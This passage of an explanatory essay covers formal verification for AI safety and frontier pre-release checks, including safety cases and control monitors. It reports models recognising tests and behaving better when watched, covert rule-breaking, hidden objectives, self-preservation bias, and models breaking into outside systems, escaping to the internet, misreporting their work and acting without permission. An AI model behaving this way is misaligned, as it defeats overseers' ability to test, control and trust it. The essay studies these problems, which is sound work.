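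Learned components are even harder to design for verification. Seshia and colleagues say that designers would need ways to derive the right training data, and perhaps the model's structure, from the specification. In 2017 they also knew of no theory for combining learned and ordinary components into a system that can be proved to meet its specification. They suggest specifying the whole system instead of its learned parts. For example, nobody can define mathematically what a pedestrian looks like, but it is easy to require that a moving car keep a minimum distance from every object.

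### A small checker for a large proof

An owner who doesn't trust the synthesis program can still trust its controller, because the four remaining combinations serve as a certificate. For each combination, the owner follows the order in the table, tries both possible inflows, and confirms that each result is also on the list. That takes eight checks, none of which depends on how the program found the list. *Safe AI* (Rueß and Burton, 2022) describes an emergency braking system in a similar way, with the condition EB(S) ⊆ S, which means that braking from any state in the safe set S leaves the car in S.

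Finding a proof can take great skill or enormous computing power, but checking one is routine. A proof checker confirms that each line of a formal proof follows from earlier ones by a permitted rule. According to *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, a proof checker needs only a few hundred lines of human-written code. The checker can therefore be independent of the designer, even if the designer writes the proof. If the checker is correct, it will reject a bad proof from a dishonest or incompetent designer.

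Design and verification remain separate in this arrangement. The designer does nearly all the work, including the search for the proof, but the evidence comes from running a checker that the designer didn't write. The user still has to trust the checker and the axioms, read the statement that was proved, and find out whether the proof is about the system in use. For example, a designer might prove that a sorting program always returns its items in alphabetical order. A program that always returns an empty list also satisfies that statement, and the checker will correctly accept its proof.

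Systems with too many states to list need a more compact certificate. One kind, a Lyapunov function, gives each state a non-negative number that keeps falling until the system settles where it should. Such functions are hard to devise for complicated systems, so researchers now train neural networks to find them. A separate program then checks whether the number falls from every state. If the network has learned badly, the check fails, so the error does not lead to a false guarantee.

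AI can learn to write ordinary proofs in much the same way. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* describes a training loop in which one model translates mathematics from English into a formal language and another tries to prove the results. Both models learn from the proofs that the checker accepts. The translation is the weak point, because the first model could turn a hard theorem into an easy one, and the second would then prove the wrong thing. The proposed loop therefore also tests whether the formal statement helps prove other results, as the original did.

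### Guaranteed Safe AI

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), David Dalrymple and 16 colleagues, including Omohundro, Russell, Seshia and Wing, propose applying this approach to AI in general. They point out that ChatGPT's developers had tested it for months, yet users got past its safeguards within a day of its release. They want developers of powerful systems to provide a numerical safety guarantee, such as an upper limit on the probability of serious harm.

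Dalrymple and colleagues grade each of the proposal's three parts, the world model, the safety specification and the verifier, by how much safety it would provide if it worked:

| Part | A low level | A middle level | A high level |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model (0 to 5) | 0: assumptions left implicit in the training data | 3: cause-and-effect models that experts have fully audited | 5: no model needed, because the specification covers every possible world |
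| Specification (0 to 7) | 1: human judges go by intuition | 3: hand-written rules for a few limited properties | 7: everything people want, in every situation |
| Verifier (0 to 10) | 1: improvised tests | 5: automated attacks that use the AI's internal states | 9: a proven upper limit on the probability of failure |

"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" argues that strong guarantees need a verifier at level 8 or above on its scale. A level 6 verifier would eventually cover every input if it ran forever, but if it stops after a week, nobody knows how much it has missed. With a level 8 verifier, the user can calculate how much is left to cover.

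The difficulty varies greatly with the task. One of their examples is an AI that translates programs from C into Rust. The specification requires the new program to behave like the old one and avoid certain security faults, and the world model only has to cover the permitted inputs and what an attacker can do. Another is an AI that diagnoses patients, which would need a model of the human body.

The world model can include uncertainty about its own accuracy. If it is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a plan that is proven safe in the model for n steps is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If ε is one in a million and the AI acts once a second, the guaranteed probability of safety is about 92% after a day and 37% after a million seconds, or just under 12 days. The AI may remain safe for much longer, but the proof would no longer give much reason to expect it.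 The guarantee is only as good as the estimate of ε, which has to come from observation.

Dalrymple and colleagues don't require the AI to be built in any particular way. It can be a neural network that nobody understands, as long as the verifier can show that the network or its output meets the specification. Their proposal therefore keeps design and verification separate, even though they want designers to make verification easier.

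### ARIA's programme in 2026

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has put £59 million into a programme based on these ideas. Dalrymple was the programme's first director. ARIA originally planned to build a "gatekeeper", an AI system that would use world models and proofs to reduce the risks from other AI agents. The programme had separate areas for tools, machine learning and real-world applications.

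ARIA has since changed much of this plan. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple attributed the first changes to the speed of progress in frontier AI. Nora Ammann has taken over as director, and Dalrymple stays on as an adviser. Her revised plan, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), says that the agency cancelled the machine-learning area and moved its £18 million into tools, because general-purpose models had improved so fast that it made less sense to train special-purpose ones. Ammann also thinks early international agreement on a gatekeeper has become less likely.

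According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, the programme also dropped a planned second round of projects on physical systems and turned mainly to cybersecurity. The original plan assumed that developers might not make the most dangerous AI openly available, which ARIA says events have disproved. In a funding call open until 1 July 2026, ARIA asked how ambitious a security-critical system teams could now verify. Although the programme is devoted to proof, it offered money for other people to test the components by attacking them, as well as money for building and proving them.

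The programme is due to end in late 2027. Ammann wants tools that let many AI agents write and check proofs at the same time, with a small trusted checker deciding what to accept. She cites earlier work in which verified components, including the seL4 microkernel, withstood sustained attacks on real systems such as a crewed helicopter. Verifying those components took a great deal of skilled labour, and more as systems grew, but AI could greatly reduce this work.

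She also says that AI agents now produce more code in an hour than a human team once produced in several months. In one test, Claude Opus 4.6 rebuilt a 16,000-line program that would have taken engineers an estimated 2 to 17 weeks. AI therefore creates more code to verify as well as better ways to verify it. The plan sets goals but does not measure how much easier proofs have become to produce, so it is weak evidence that verification is catching up.

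As AI does more of the search for proofs, people's attention shifts to what is being proved. Ammann expects trust to depend increasingly on the specifications and assumptions. Part of the programme is about helping people find mistakes in them, which is much closer to validation than to proof.

### Dickson's objections

In 2024 Andrew Dickson argued that formal verification would not provide strong guarantees against the major threats from AI in the near term. He wrote that proofs work on symbols, and that the physical world is too complicated to turn into symbols accurately. He considered a proposal for DNA-making machines that come with a proof that they can't cause harm. He thought researchers would have to simulate a whole human body for years to predict what a new virus would do to a person. A human body has about 36 trillion cells, and one of the most advanced cell simulations of 2022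 covered a single, very simple cell for 20 minutes.

Omohundro replied that he had something simpler in mind. The machine would refuse to make any DNA sequence without a digital signature from an authority that had approved it. The proof would only have to show that the machine refuses unsigned sequences, so nobody would have to simulate a virus. This is a good answer for the machine, but the authority still has to decide which sequences are safe. If it signs a dangerous one by mistake, the machine will make it, and the proof will still be correct.

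*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* offers a more general reply to such objections. It argues that if an AI is dangerous because it can reliably carry out complicated plans, it must be possible to predict the world fairly accurately. This is reasonable but doesn't go far enough, because the AI needs accurate predictions only for the plan it chooses, while the proof has to cover every plan it might choose. The AI's knowledge may also be stored in a network that no human can read.

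Dickson next objected that even a perfect model needs accurate data about the starting conditions. He pointed to a project at Google that took years to map about a millionth of a human brain and produced 1.4 petabytes of data. Dalrymple and colleagues had admitted in a footnote that perfect knowledge of physics isn't enough to tell whether a molecule is toxic, because that also depends on facts about human cells. They said researchers would have to infer such facts cautiously from data, and Dickson complained that they had no real solution.

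A proof doesn't always need exact starting conditions. Omohundro gave the example of a weight on a spring. If the spring has stiffness k and the total energy is at most E, the weight can never move further than √(2E/k) from its resting point. An engineer who knows only an upper limit on the energy can therefore prove how far the weight could ever move, without a simulation. This works because energy is conserved, and another critic doubted that any similar rule exists for a large neural network. Omohundro agreed that intelligent systems are hard to predict in detail, but thought engineers could still prove that they stay within set limits. Dickson's objection therefore fails for many machines, but it still applies when the guarantee depends on the state of a human body or mind.

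He also argued that proving something about a model does not prove it about the world. Engineers used formal verification on the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021, but their proof covered bugs in the program, not whether the landing would succeed. About half of all earlier Mars missions had failed, and according to one analysis, software accounted for about 20% of the risk. On those figures, perfect software would have cut the failure rate only from 50% to about 40%.

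Dalrymple and colleagues reply that every safety method depends on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least requires writing them down. They are right that testing depends on such assumptions too, so proof is no worse than testing in this respect. But Dickson disputed whether proof could give a guarantee, and their reply doesn't show that it can.

Omohundro argued in defence that engineers already build reliable bridges using equations, tables and design rules, and that a proof checker could confirm that an AI's bridge design follows all of them. A critic objected that the rules work because the people who use them want the bridge to stand. A designer who wanted it to fall could obey every rule and exploit whatever the rules leave out. Omohundro accepted that current engineering rules would not withstand such a designer. He wanted proofs that cover everything a specified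 class of attackers could do.

That still requires somebody to specify the class correctly. In the Rowhammer attack, a program reads certain memory cells repeatedly until the electrical disturbance changes the data in neighbouring cells. The chip's digital design can be correct and still allow the attack, because it leaves out this physical effect. Omohundro wants engineers to add the effect to their models and prove programs safe from it. They can do that now, but a proof written before researchers discovered the effect would not have covered it.

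Dickson also questioned how a buyer could know that the machine they receive is the one described in the proof. Omohundro suggested hardware that erases its secret keys when it detects tampering. That would help after the machine leaves the factory, but the buyer would still need some assurance about how the factory made it. In 2026 Ammann listed the same question among the programme's unsolved problems.

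Dickson's case is strongest against the broad promise that proofs will show AI systems to be harmless in the world, and much weaker against proofs about software and locks, where the model can be very close to the real thing. ARIA's move to cybersecurity takes it towards the kind of problem that even Dickson thought formal methods could help with. He was more sceptical that AI would bring a breakthrough in time. Omohundro expected AI to prove theorems as well as a human with a doctorate by 2026, and progress since then has favoured his view of proof-writing. But Dickson had already accepted that AI would help find proofs. He doubted the building of models and the collection of data, which better proof-writing doesn't address.

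### Systems that design their successors

An AI system might design its own successor, which would design another, and so on. If each system could prove that the next one was safe, people would need to verify only the first. Russell and colleagues warn that a powerful formal system becomes inconsistent if it gains this assurance about similar systems in the obvious way. Benya Fallenstein and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, studied the problem in 2014 and 2015.

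Consider a system A that acts only when it can prove that the action is safe, using a set of axioms and rules T. It designs a faster system, B, which follows the same policy and also uses T. Before switching B on, A wants to prove that everything B does will be safe. A knows that B will act only on claims that T proves. So A needs to show that whatever T proves is true. If □P means "T proves P", A must prove

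□P → P

for every claim P that B might act on.

The logician Martin Löb proved in 1955 that this is much harder than it looks. Löb's theorem says that if T proves □P → P, then T also proves P itself. One proof uses Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, which says that a consistent system strong enough for ordinary arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency:

1. Suppose T proves □P → P.
2. Add the assumption that P is false, and call the enlarged system T′. Since P is false in T′, and □P would make it true, T′ proves that T does not prove P.
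3. If T does not prove P, adding "P is false" to T causes no contradiction. So T′ proves that T′ is consistent.
4. By Gödel's theorem, T′ must then be inconsistent. The assumption that P is false therefore contradicts T, which means that T proves P.

Suppose T could prove □P → P for every claim P. Then it could prove this for the claim that 1 = 2, and by Löb's theorem it would also prove that 1 = 2. A consistent reasoner therefore cannot prove that everything its own system proves is true.

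Suppose B might open a valve after proving that this is safe. By this result, A can prove "if T proves that opening the valve is safe, then it is safe" only if A can already prove that opening the valve is safe. To approve B in advance this way, A would have to work out for itself every conclusion that B might act on, which would leave little reason to build B.

Despite the theorem, A can still check B's proofs one at a time. Once B has written a proof that opening the valve is safe, A can read it and reach the same conclusion. A small proof checker between B and the valve could also check each proof. But this works only while the checker stays in place, and B would have to wait for its approval before every action.

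A can also approve B in advance if A uses a stronger formal system than B does. If A uses T plus an axiom that everything T proves is true, it can trust B, which uses only T. But B can't trust a successor that also uses T on the same grounds. Each generation must use a weaker formal system than the last, so an agent that starts with ten layers of such axioms can approve only ten generations this way. Researchers have found constructions that let the chain continue indefinitely, but these apply to highly simplified agents.

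Another approach is to replace certainty with probability. In 2016 Scott Garrabrant and colleagues described a reasoner that gives probabilities to mathematical claims and improves them over time. In many cases it learns to trust its own later judgements without proof that they are always right. The method is far too slow for practical use, and trusting its own later judgements is different from trusting a new design.

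Proving something narrower about the successor may be more practical. For example, A could show that B's program can never command more than a certain speed, without proving that B's reasoning is sound. This avoids the obstacle from Löb's theorem because the proof is about what the program can do and doesn't assume that B's conclusions are true. Engineers already prove properties like this about ordinary software. They would need a new proof whenever a successor changed the part of the program that enforces the limit.

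## Checking frontier AI models before release

Nobody can yet prove that a leading AI model behaves as its developers want, so developers rely on weaker kinds of evidence. They write down how the model should behave, measure what it can do, test how it acts, have people try to make it misbehave, and examine its inner workings. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes such tests as proxies, because no developer can test a model in every situation it might encounter.

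This evidence has been strong enough to stop releases, but deciding when it justifies a release is much harder, especially if the model can recognise a test.

### What a pass means

Developers first need a specification of how the model should behave. OpenAI's is the Model Spec, a public document in ordinary English. Some of its principles, such as honesty, are too loose for a program to check exactly, so a person or another model has to judge each response. If a model passes, the judge approved its responses on the principles and cases tested. The judge may have been wrong. The Model Spec may also describe the wrong behavior, which is a question for validation.

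An alignment evaluation is a fixed set of tasks that developers use to look for unwanted behaviour. The system cards for GPT-6.2, the documents OpenAI publishes about its tests of the model, cover behaviours such as getting round restrictions, hiding obstacles from users, taking destructive actions, and carrying out unauthorised requests from other AI agents. OpenAI often writes such a test after finding a failure, so a pass mainly shows that a known problem has become rarer.

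Capability evaluations test whether a model could cause serious harm if it, or someone using it, tried. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) describes how developers can argue that a model couldn't. A red team, a group of people who play the attacker, lists ways to cause the harm, then designs simpler tasks that anyone following those plans would have to be able to do. Developers train the model on the simpler tasks, for example with human demonstrations, and if it still fails, they conclude that it couldn't carry out the plans.

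The training matters because an untrained model might fail for lack of practice or on purpose. But the red team may have missed a plan, and users may later connect the model to software that makes it more capable. Clymer and colleagues ask a red team to show that it is about as good at finding plans as the people it is worried about, and don't expect it to think of everything.

Red teams also attack a model's safeguards directly. OpenAI says that GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model of September 2026, is much harder to jailbreak than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and cites tests by its own staff and by outsiders. That comparison only requires the testers to have tried about equally hard on both models. But as with the image classifiers, an attack may fail only because it was poor, so to show that nobody can jailbreak Astra, the testers would have to match the combined effort of all its users,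 who have more time and more ideas.

An interpretability audit looks inside the model for problems. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a language model to pursue a hidden objective, then asked four teams to investigate it without telling them what the objective was. Three teams could examine the model's weights and training data, and all three found the objective. The fourth team, which could only prompt the model, did not find it.

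Exercises like this measure how well auditors find planted objectives, which makes a clean audit easier to interpret. Auditors who find most of them would probably also find a similar objective that arose naturally. But natural objectives may differ from planted ones, and nobody knows how often real models have them. Developers have also begun to look inside models before training ends. Goodfire, an interpretability company, will analyse OpenAI's models during training runs and publish what it finds, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

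### When a model recognises the test

All the behavioural tests rely on the inference that a model that behaves well in a test will behave well in similar situations in use. Evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell that it is in a test, can undermine that inference because the model may behave well only when it detects a test. The *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), from the British government's AI Security Institute, explains that a simulated scenario is informative only if the model acts in it as it would in a real one.

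Suppose a model misbehaves in a share m of test cases and recognises a share a of them as tests. If it never misbehaves in the cases it recognises, then all the failures come from the rest, where the failure rate is

m / (1 − a)

Suppose a model never misbehaves when it recognises that it is being tested. If it misbehaves in 1% of all test cases and recognises 13% of them as tests, its rate in the unrecognised cases is about 1.15%, so the test was only slightly too optimistic. If it recognises 80%, the rate is 5%. If it recognises every case, the measured rate is zero and the tester learns nothing about how the model behaves in use.

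The 13% figure comes from Anthropic, which reported in September 2025 that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had mentioned the possibility of a test in about that share of the conversations in an automated audit. The correction may still be large, because a model can recognise a test without mentioning it. It may also be best at recognising the cases that matter most, because a scenario that offers an easy chance to steal or lie tends to look contrived. The formula m / (1 − a) assumes that recognised and unrecognised cases are equally tempting. If the model recognises all the tempting ones, the true rate could be far higher than the formula gives.

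Researchers can also measure a model's awareness of being tested by asking it. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Joe Needham and colleagues showed models a mixture of tests and real conversations and asked how likely each was to be a test. Given one of each, Gemini 2.5 Pro would rate the test as more likely to be one about 83% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and 92% for people. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) cites later work in which the ability grows with model size. It also mentions an outside evaluator that declined to assess a frontier model's alignment because the model talked about being in a test so often that the results would have been unreliable.

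A model's awareness that it is being tested does not always invalidate the test. The UK AISI case study distinguishes between features of the test setting and features of the task itself. If a task raises suspicion because it is strange, and users give the model equally strange tasks, those will raise suspicion too, so the test still represents real use.

In September 2025, Apollo Research and OpenAI reported training two OpenAI models not to take covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or withholding information. Across a wide range of tests, the rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini. But the models' written reasoning often mentioned that they might be in a test. When the researchers altered that reasoning, the models took covert actions less often the more aware they were of being tested. The researchers concluded that this awareness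 might account for part of the improvement, but couldn't say how much.

### Suppressing the signs of recognition

Researchers can try to remove the awareness and run the test again. At each layer of a language model, the calculation passes through a long list of numbers, h. To find a direction v that goes with recognising a test, researchers can run the model on tests and on ordinary conversations and take the average difference between the two sets of h. While the model runs, they replace h with

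h + λv

In activation steering, a positive steering coefficient λ pushes the model towards treating its situation as a test, and a negative λ pushes it away. If misbehaviour rises when the researchers steer the model away from believing it is being tested, that belief was probably suppressing some of the misbehaviour.

Nobody knows how a commercial model would behave if it were unaware of being tested, so Tim Hua and colleagues (2025) first tried the method on a model whose behavior in real use they knew. In *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act Like They Are Deployed*, they trained a model to add optional notes called type hints to its code during tests and to leave them out in real use. They found v in the original model, before this training. Steering then made the trained model behave as if in real use, even when the prompt contained a clear sign of a test. The experiment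 shows that steering can work, but natural awareness may be harder to remove than awareness trained into a model.

Anthropic used similar methods on Claude Sonnet 4.5 before releasing it. Suppressing some of the internal signs that the model recognised it was being tested moderately increased misbehaviour, so the ordinary test results had made the model look somewhat better behaved than it was.

Results have differed in other models. *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) measured how often models favoured their own survival. In Llama 3.3 Nemotron 49B, suppressing awareness left the rate almost unchanged, while increasing it cut the rate from 56.7% to 39.9%. In Qwen3-30B-Thinking, steering awareness in one direction lowered the rate from 33.2% to 22.4%, and steering it in the other lowered the rate to 27.0%.

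The paper notes that suppression did not raise the rate in either model, as it should have if the models had been hiding their true tendencies in tests. This is somewhat reassuring, but less than it seems, because Nemotron used words that suggest awareness in only 0.8% of cases before any steering, so there may have been almost nothing to suppress. And if Qwen's rate falls whichever direction researchers steer it, the steering itself may be disrupting the model. Steering by the same amount in random directions would help separate this disruption from the effect of changing the model's awareness.

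Internal steering is also not always the best tool. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) studied a model that outputs a marker when it treats a prompt as a test. Adding a line to the prompt saying that the scenario was not an evaluation almost eliminated the marker and worked better than steering. A line saying that the model was deployed had a much weaker effect, perhaps because developers can evaluate deployed models too. A more capable model may not believe either line.

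It is also unclear why models behave differently in tests. The worrying explanation is that they are hiding bad intentions. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) offers another explanation, which is that models try to please whoever is testing them. When researchers steered the open model GPT-OSS-20b along directions related to flattery, its evaluation awareness rose about as much as when they steered it along directions related to scheming.

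A model's reason for behaving differently in tests affects which way the results are wrong. A model that hides bad intentions behaves better in tests than in use, but one that wants to please may behave worse in tests if it infers that the researchers hope to catch it cheating. OpenAI found a similar pattern in models that often reason about how they are being judged, which respected warnings more often in production than in comparable tests. Evaluators therefore can't correct a test score simply by assuming that the model behaves worse in use.

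The same study did find that models with better test scores tended to behave better in production. Tests may therefore be more reliable for ranking models than for estimating how often each one will misbehave. OpenAI warns, though, that a test environment that looks realistic to one generation of models may look artificial to the next.

Under OpenAI's September 2026 training guidelines, developers should track whether models recognise tests and set thresholds that block further progress, according to The Indian Express. Training a model to stop mentioning tests would make the threshold ineffective, because the model could still recognise them without saying so. Similarly, grading a model's chain of thought can lead it to hide plans to cheat.

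### Joining the evidence in a safety case

A safety case combines the different tests into one argument and states the assumptions the argument depends on. Clymer and colleagues make the usual standard, "acceptably safe", more exact for advanced AI by having the developer argue that the probability of a catastrophe during a fixed period of use is below a threshold such as 0.1%. Someone else then assesses the argument.

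In this scheme, the developer first describes the whole system, including the people and software around the model, and where it will operate. The developer then lists the unacceptable outcomes, such as theft of the model's weights, and states the assumptions about the setting. Next, the developer divides the system into parts and argues that no part is likely to cause those outcomes alone, then argues the same about combinations of parts. This last step catches dangers that a test of one model would miss, such as two agents that are harmful only in combination.

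Clymer and colleagues sort the arguments into four types:

| Type | What the developer argues | What is hardest to show |
|---|---|---|
| Inability | The AI could not cause a catastrophe in any realistic setting | The red team has thought of the plans that matter |
| Control | The AI could not cause one with the present safeguards around it | Neither the AI nor its users can get past the safeguards |
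| Trustworthiness | The AI could cause one, but reliably behaves as intended | Good behaviour in tests continues in use |
| Deference | Credible AI advisers judge the system to be safe | The advisers are competent and honest |

They expect developers to move down the table as models become more capable. Inability is the simplest argument, but developers can no longer use it once a model can do the dangerous tasks. They name two problems with trustworthiness arguments, both familiar from ordinary software. Conditions in use may differ from those in the test, and a rare input that never appeared in testing may trigger a disaster.

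In a hypothetical case, a company wants to use an AI agent on 2,000 programming tasks, and the unacceptable outcome is that the agent deletes another project's files. A monitor blocks any deletion it detects.

| Claim | Evidence | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| The agent attempts such a deletion in fewer than 1 task in 1,000 | No attempts in 3,000 test tasks | The agent behaves in use as it does in tests |
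| The monitor misses fewer than 1 attempt in 100 | It blocked all 300 attempts staged by a red team | The agent's attempts are no harder to notice than the red team's |
| The chance of a deletion in 2,000 tasks is at most about 2% | 2,000 × 1/1,000 × 1/100 | The company doesn't change the agent, the monitor or the kind of task |

The first claim is a trustworthiness argument and the second is a control argument, and the company needs both. Each limit holds with 95% confidence, by the 3/n rule. If the agent recognised the tests and attempts a deletion in one out of ten real tasks, the evidence in the table would be the same, but the chance of at least one deletion could be 86%. If the company states in writing its assumption that the agent behaves the same way in tests and in real use, an assessor can at least ask what supports it.

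*Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (Balesni, Hobbhahn and colleagues, 2024) sketches three arguments a developer could make about the risk that a model secretly works against its developers: the model can't scheme, it can't do harm by scheming, or safeguards would stop it even if it tried. The paper acknowledges that developers can't yet justify many of the assumptions behind these arguments.

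*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) outlines a safety argument for a model trained by debate, a method meant to teach it honesty. The argument needs four claims: the model has become good at debate, being good at debate makes it mostly honest, it stays about as honest in use, and its job can tolerate some errors. The first claim is the easiest to test, but even a perfect debating score would not establish the other three. The paper lists the research still needed before the argument could convince anyone.

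Clymer and colleagues also recommend that assessors read a "risk case", an argument that the system is dangerous, alongside the safety case. Whoever writes the risk case has a reason to look for weak assumptions that the developer would prefer not to examine.

### Checks that changed a release

Pre-release checks changed how OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI said after internal evaluations that it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities, as Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires adequate safeguards before release for a model with High capability, and also during development for one with Critical capability. OpenAI expanded its safety tests and paused internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements, without waiting for proof that Astra had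 reached the Critical level. In September it released the model but limited the strongest cyber capabilities to a small group of trusted testers, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026).

Less than a month later, on 28 September, OpenAI said it was holding back GPT-6.1 Astra because of internal test results. In remarks to the Wall Street Journal quoted by thezvi, Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model was worse than GPT-6 Astra in two ways. It was less honest with users about what it had and hadn't done, and it pushed ahead with tasks without asking permission, sometimes turning to outside tools even when that might be unsafe. *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) quotes her as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar".

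This is the clearest public example of a check stopping a planned release, and several circumstances made the decision easier. OpenAI could compare the model with its predecessor, and tests seem to be better at comparing models than at measuring absolute rates. The failures were also common enough to show up in testing. OpenAI lost fairly little by holding the model back, since the predecessor was only weeks old and the company hopes to train the same base model further. Sam Altman called the decision part of the normal course of business because the model would not have been good for users. OpenAI would find it harder to hold back a model that was dangerous but pleasant to use.

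Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote on 30 November that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models because its misuse classifiers, the programs that detect harmful requests, were not yet good enough. The company had also limited internal use of one model while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring, as Johnson (2026) reports in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*.

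Anthropic also delayed the start of training for its next model from November to January. Johnson links that six-week delay to the release, but Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* treats the two as separate decisions. According to WSOC-TV's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, Amodei said the training delay was not a response to any specific incident or concern, so only the release decision clearly followed from a check that found something inadequate.

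These cases show that checks can stop a release, but not how often they fail to stop one when they should. A list of delayed models leaves out any that were wrongly approved, and the companies chose both the tests and the standards.

### Harm before release

Checking a model before release does not prevent harm that the model does during the check. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists cases from 2026 in which models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta broke into other organisations' systems, mostly during tests. Some developers learned of the break-ins late. Anthropic identified three affected organisations after reviewing 141,000 evaluation runs. In September, after a newspaper asked about it, Google disclosed what its model had done in May.

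Some of this harm is hard to undo. The long-running OpenAI model, whose failures led the company to pause access to it, disobeyed its instructions during an internal evaluation and published its work outside the company. OpenAI withdrew the work quickly, but other people had already seen it and used it in their own work.

Developers have to let a model act to test how it acts, so the test depends on its own assumptions. The most important is that nothing the model does can reach the outside world. On 20 September, an OpenAI model in training gained limited access to the internet, violating that assumption. OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to ITHome's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*.

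Developers have responded by moving checks to earlier stages. OpenAI now requires a model like Astra to pass an alignment evaluation before anyone uses it internally. In August it held back its largest planned reinforcement-learning run to "establish more evidence of alignment before proceeding", as quoted in Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). OpenAI later explained that it restarted the run on 28 August, after setting new safety and security requirements.

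In its September guidelines, OpenAI goes further and wants developers to make a safety case for frontier training itself. However, it calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and says they are hard to make as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power. The guidelines cover reinforcement learning but not internal or public use, which fall under other rules.

A safety case for training is difficult to make because the model it concerns does not exist yet. The developer can test smaller models, earlier versions and saved copies from the run so far. These tests only provide evidence about other systems, so the argument has to assume that the next stage of training won't change the behaviour abruptly. That assumption could be wrong, since OpenAI says that new complexity emerges at each new level of capability. The developer can reduce the risk by testing more often, which leaves less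 training between checks.

The environment a model runs in is easier to check in advance than the model itself. Engineers can specify that a training environment has no route to the internet, then test this by attacking it. Because such barriers sometimes fail, OpenAI also monitors the models as they work. Help Net Security reports that OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of noticing a concern, and that the monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of running the models. According to ITHome, a separate control can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to do so. The barriers still matter more than the monitoring, because a model can do a lot of damage in 30 minutes.

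On 30 November both companies proposed requiring all developers to make checks at earlier stages, not only before public release. OpenAI wants developers to show that they have sufficient safeguards before they build more powerful systems, starting with the ability to reliably monitor a model's behaviour, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). Amodei wants a law that requires companies to assess the risks before training or internal use and lets regulators block either, as Mathur explains in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*.

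### Weak evidence and graded decisions

Some people would not call any of this verification, because the specification is loose, the tests cover a tiny share of possible situations, and the model may recognise the tests. Thezvi praises OpenAI's guidelines as far better than present practice, but doubts that following all of them would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced AI. One of his worries is that the guidelines list dangers to check for, so any danger they omit goes unchecked.

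Few decisions need certainty. OpenAI's framework sets stricter requirements as capability rises, and Clymer and colleagues want regulators to accept less risk where the possible harm is greater, as aviation authorities do. A company can give a model to 100 employees, watch it closely and withdraw it if it misbehaves. That requires much less evidence than publishing the model's weights, which the company can never take back.

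Suppose that one candidate model in five has a serious fault. A set of tests flags 80% of the faulty models and wrongly flags 10% of the sound ones. A model that passes then has a fault with probability

(0.2 × 0.2) / (0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.9) ≈ 5%

A fall from 20% to 5% is useful, and 5% may be low enough for a closely watched trial. But if faulty models usually recognise the tests, so that the tests flag only 20% of them, the company learns almost nothing from a pass, because the figure falls only to about 18%.

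There is a good case for relying on graded evidence when mistakes are visible, limited and reversible. GPT-6.1 Astra's faults showed up in tests, and OpenAI could keep the old model. Such tests are verification in the broad sense, provided the developer states which specification they check and which assumptions they depend on.

Test results give much weaker assurance about catastrophes than about lesser harms. Suppose there is a 5% chance that a model behaves quite differently in use than in tests, and a 10% chance of catastrophe if it does. The risk is then at least 0.5%, five times the 0.1% threshold that Clymer and colleagues give as an example. Running ten times as many of the same tests wouldn't lower this risk, because the doubt is about whether the tests represent real use. The developer would need evidence that they do, or safeguards that work even if they don't.
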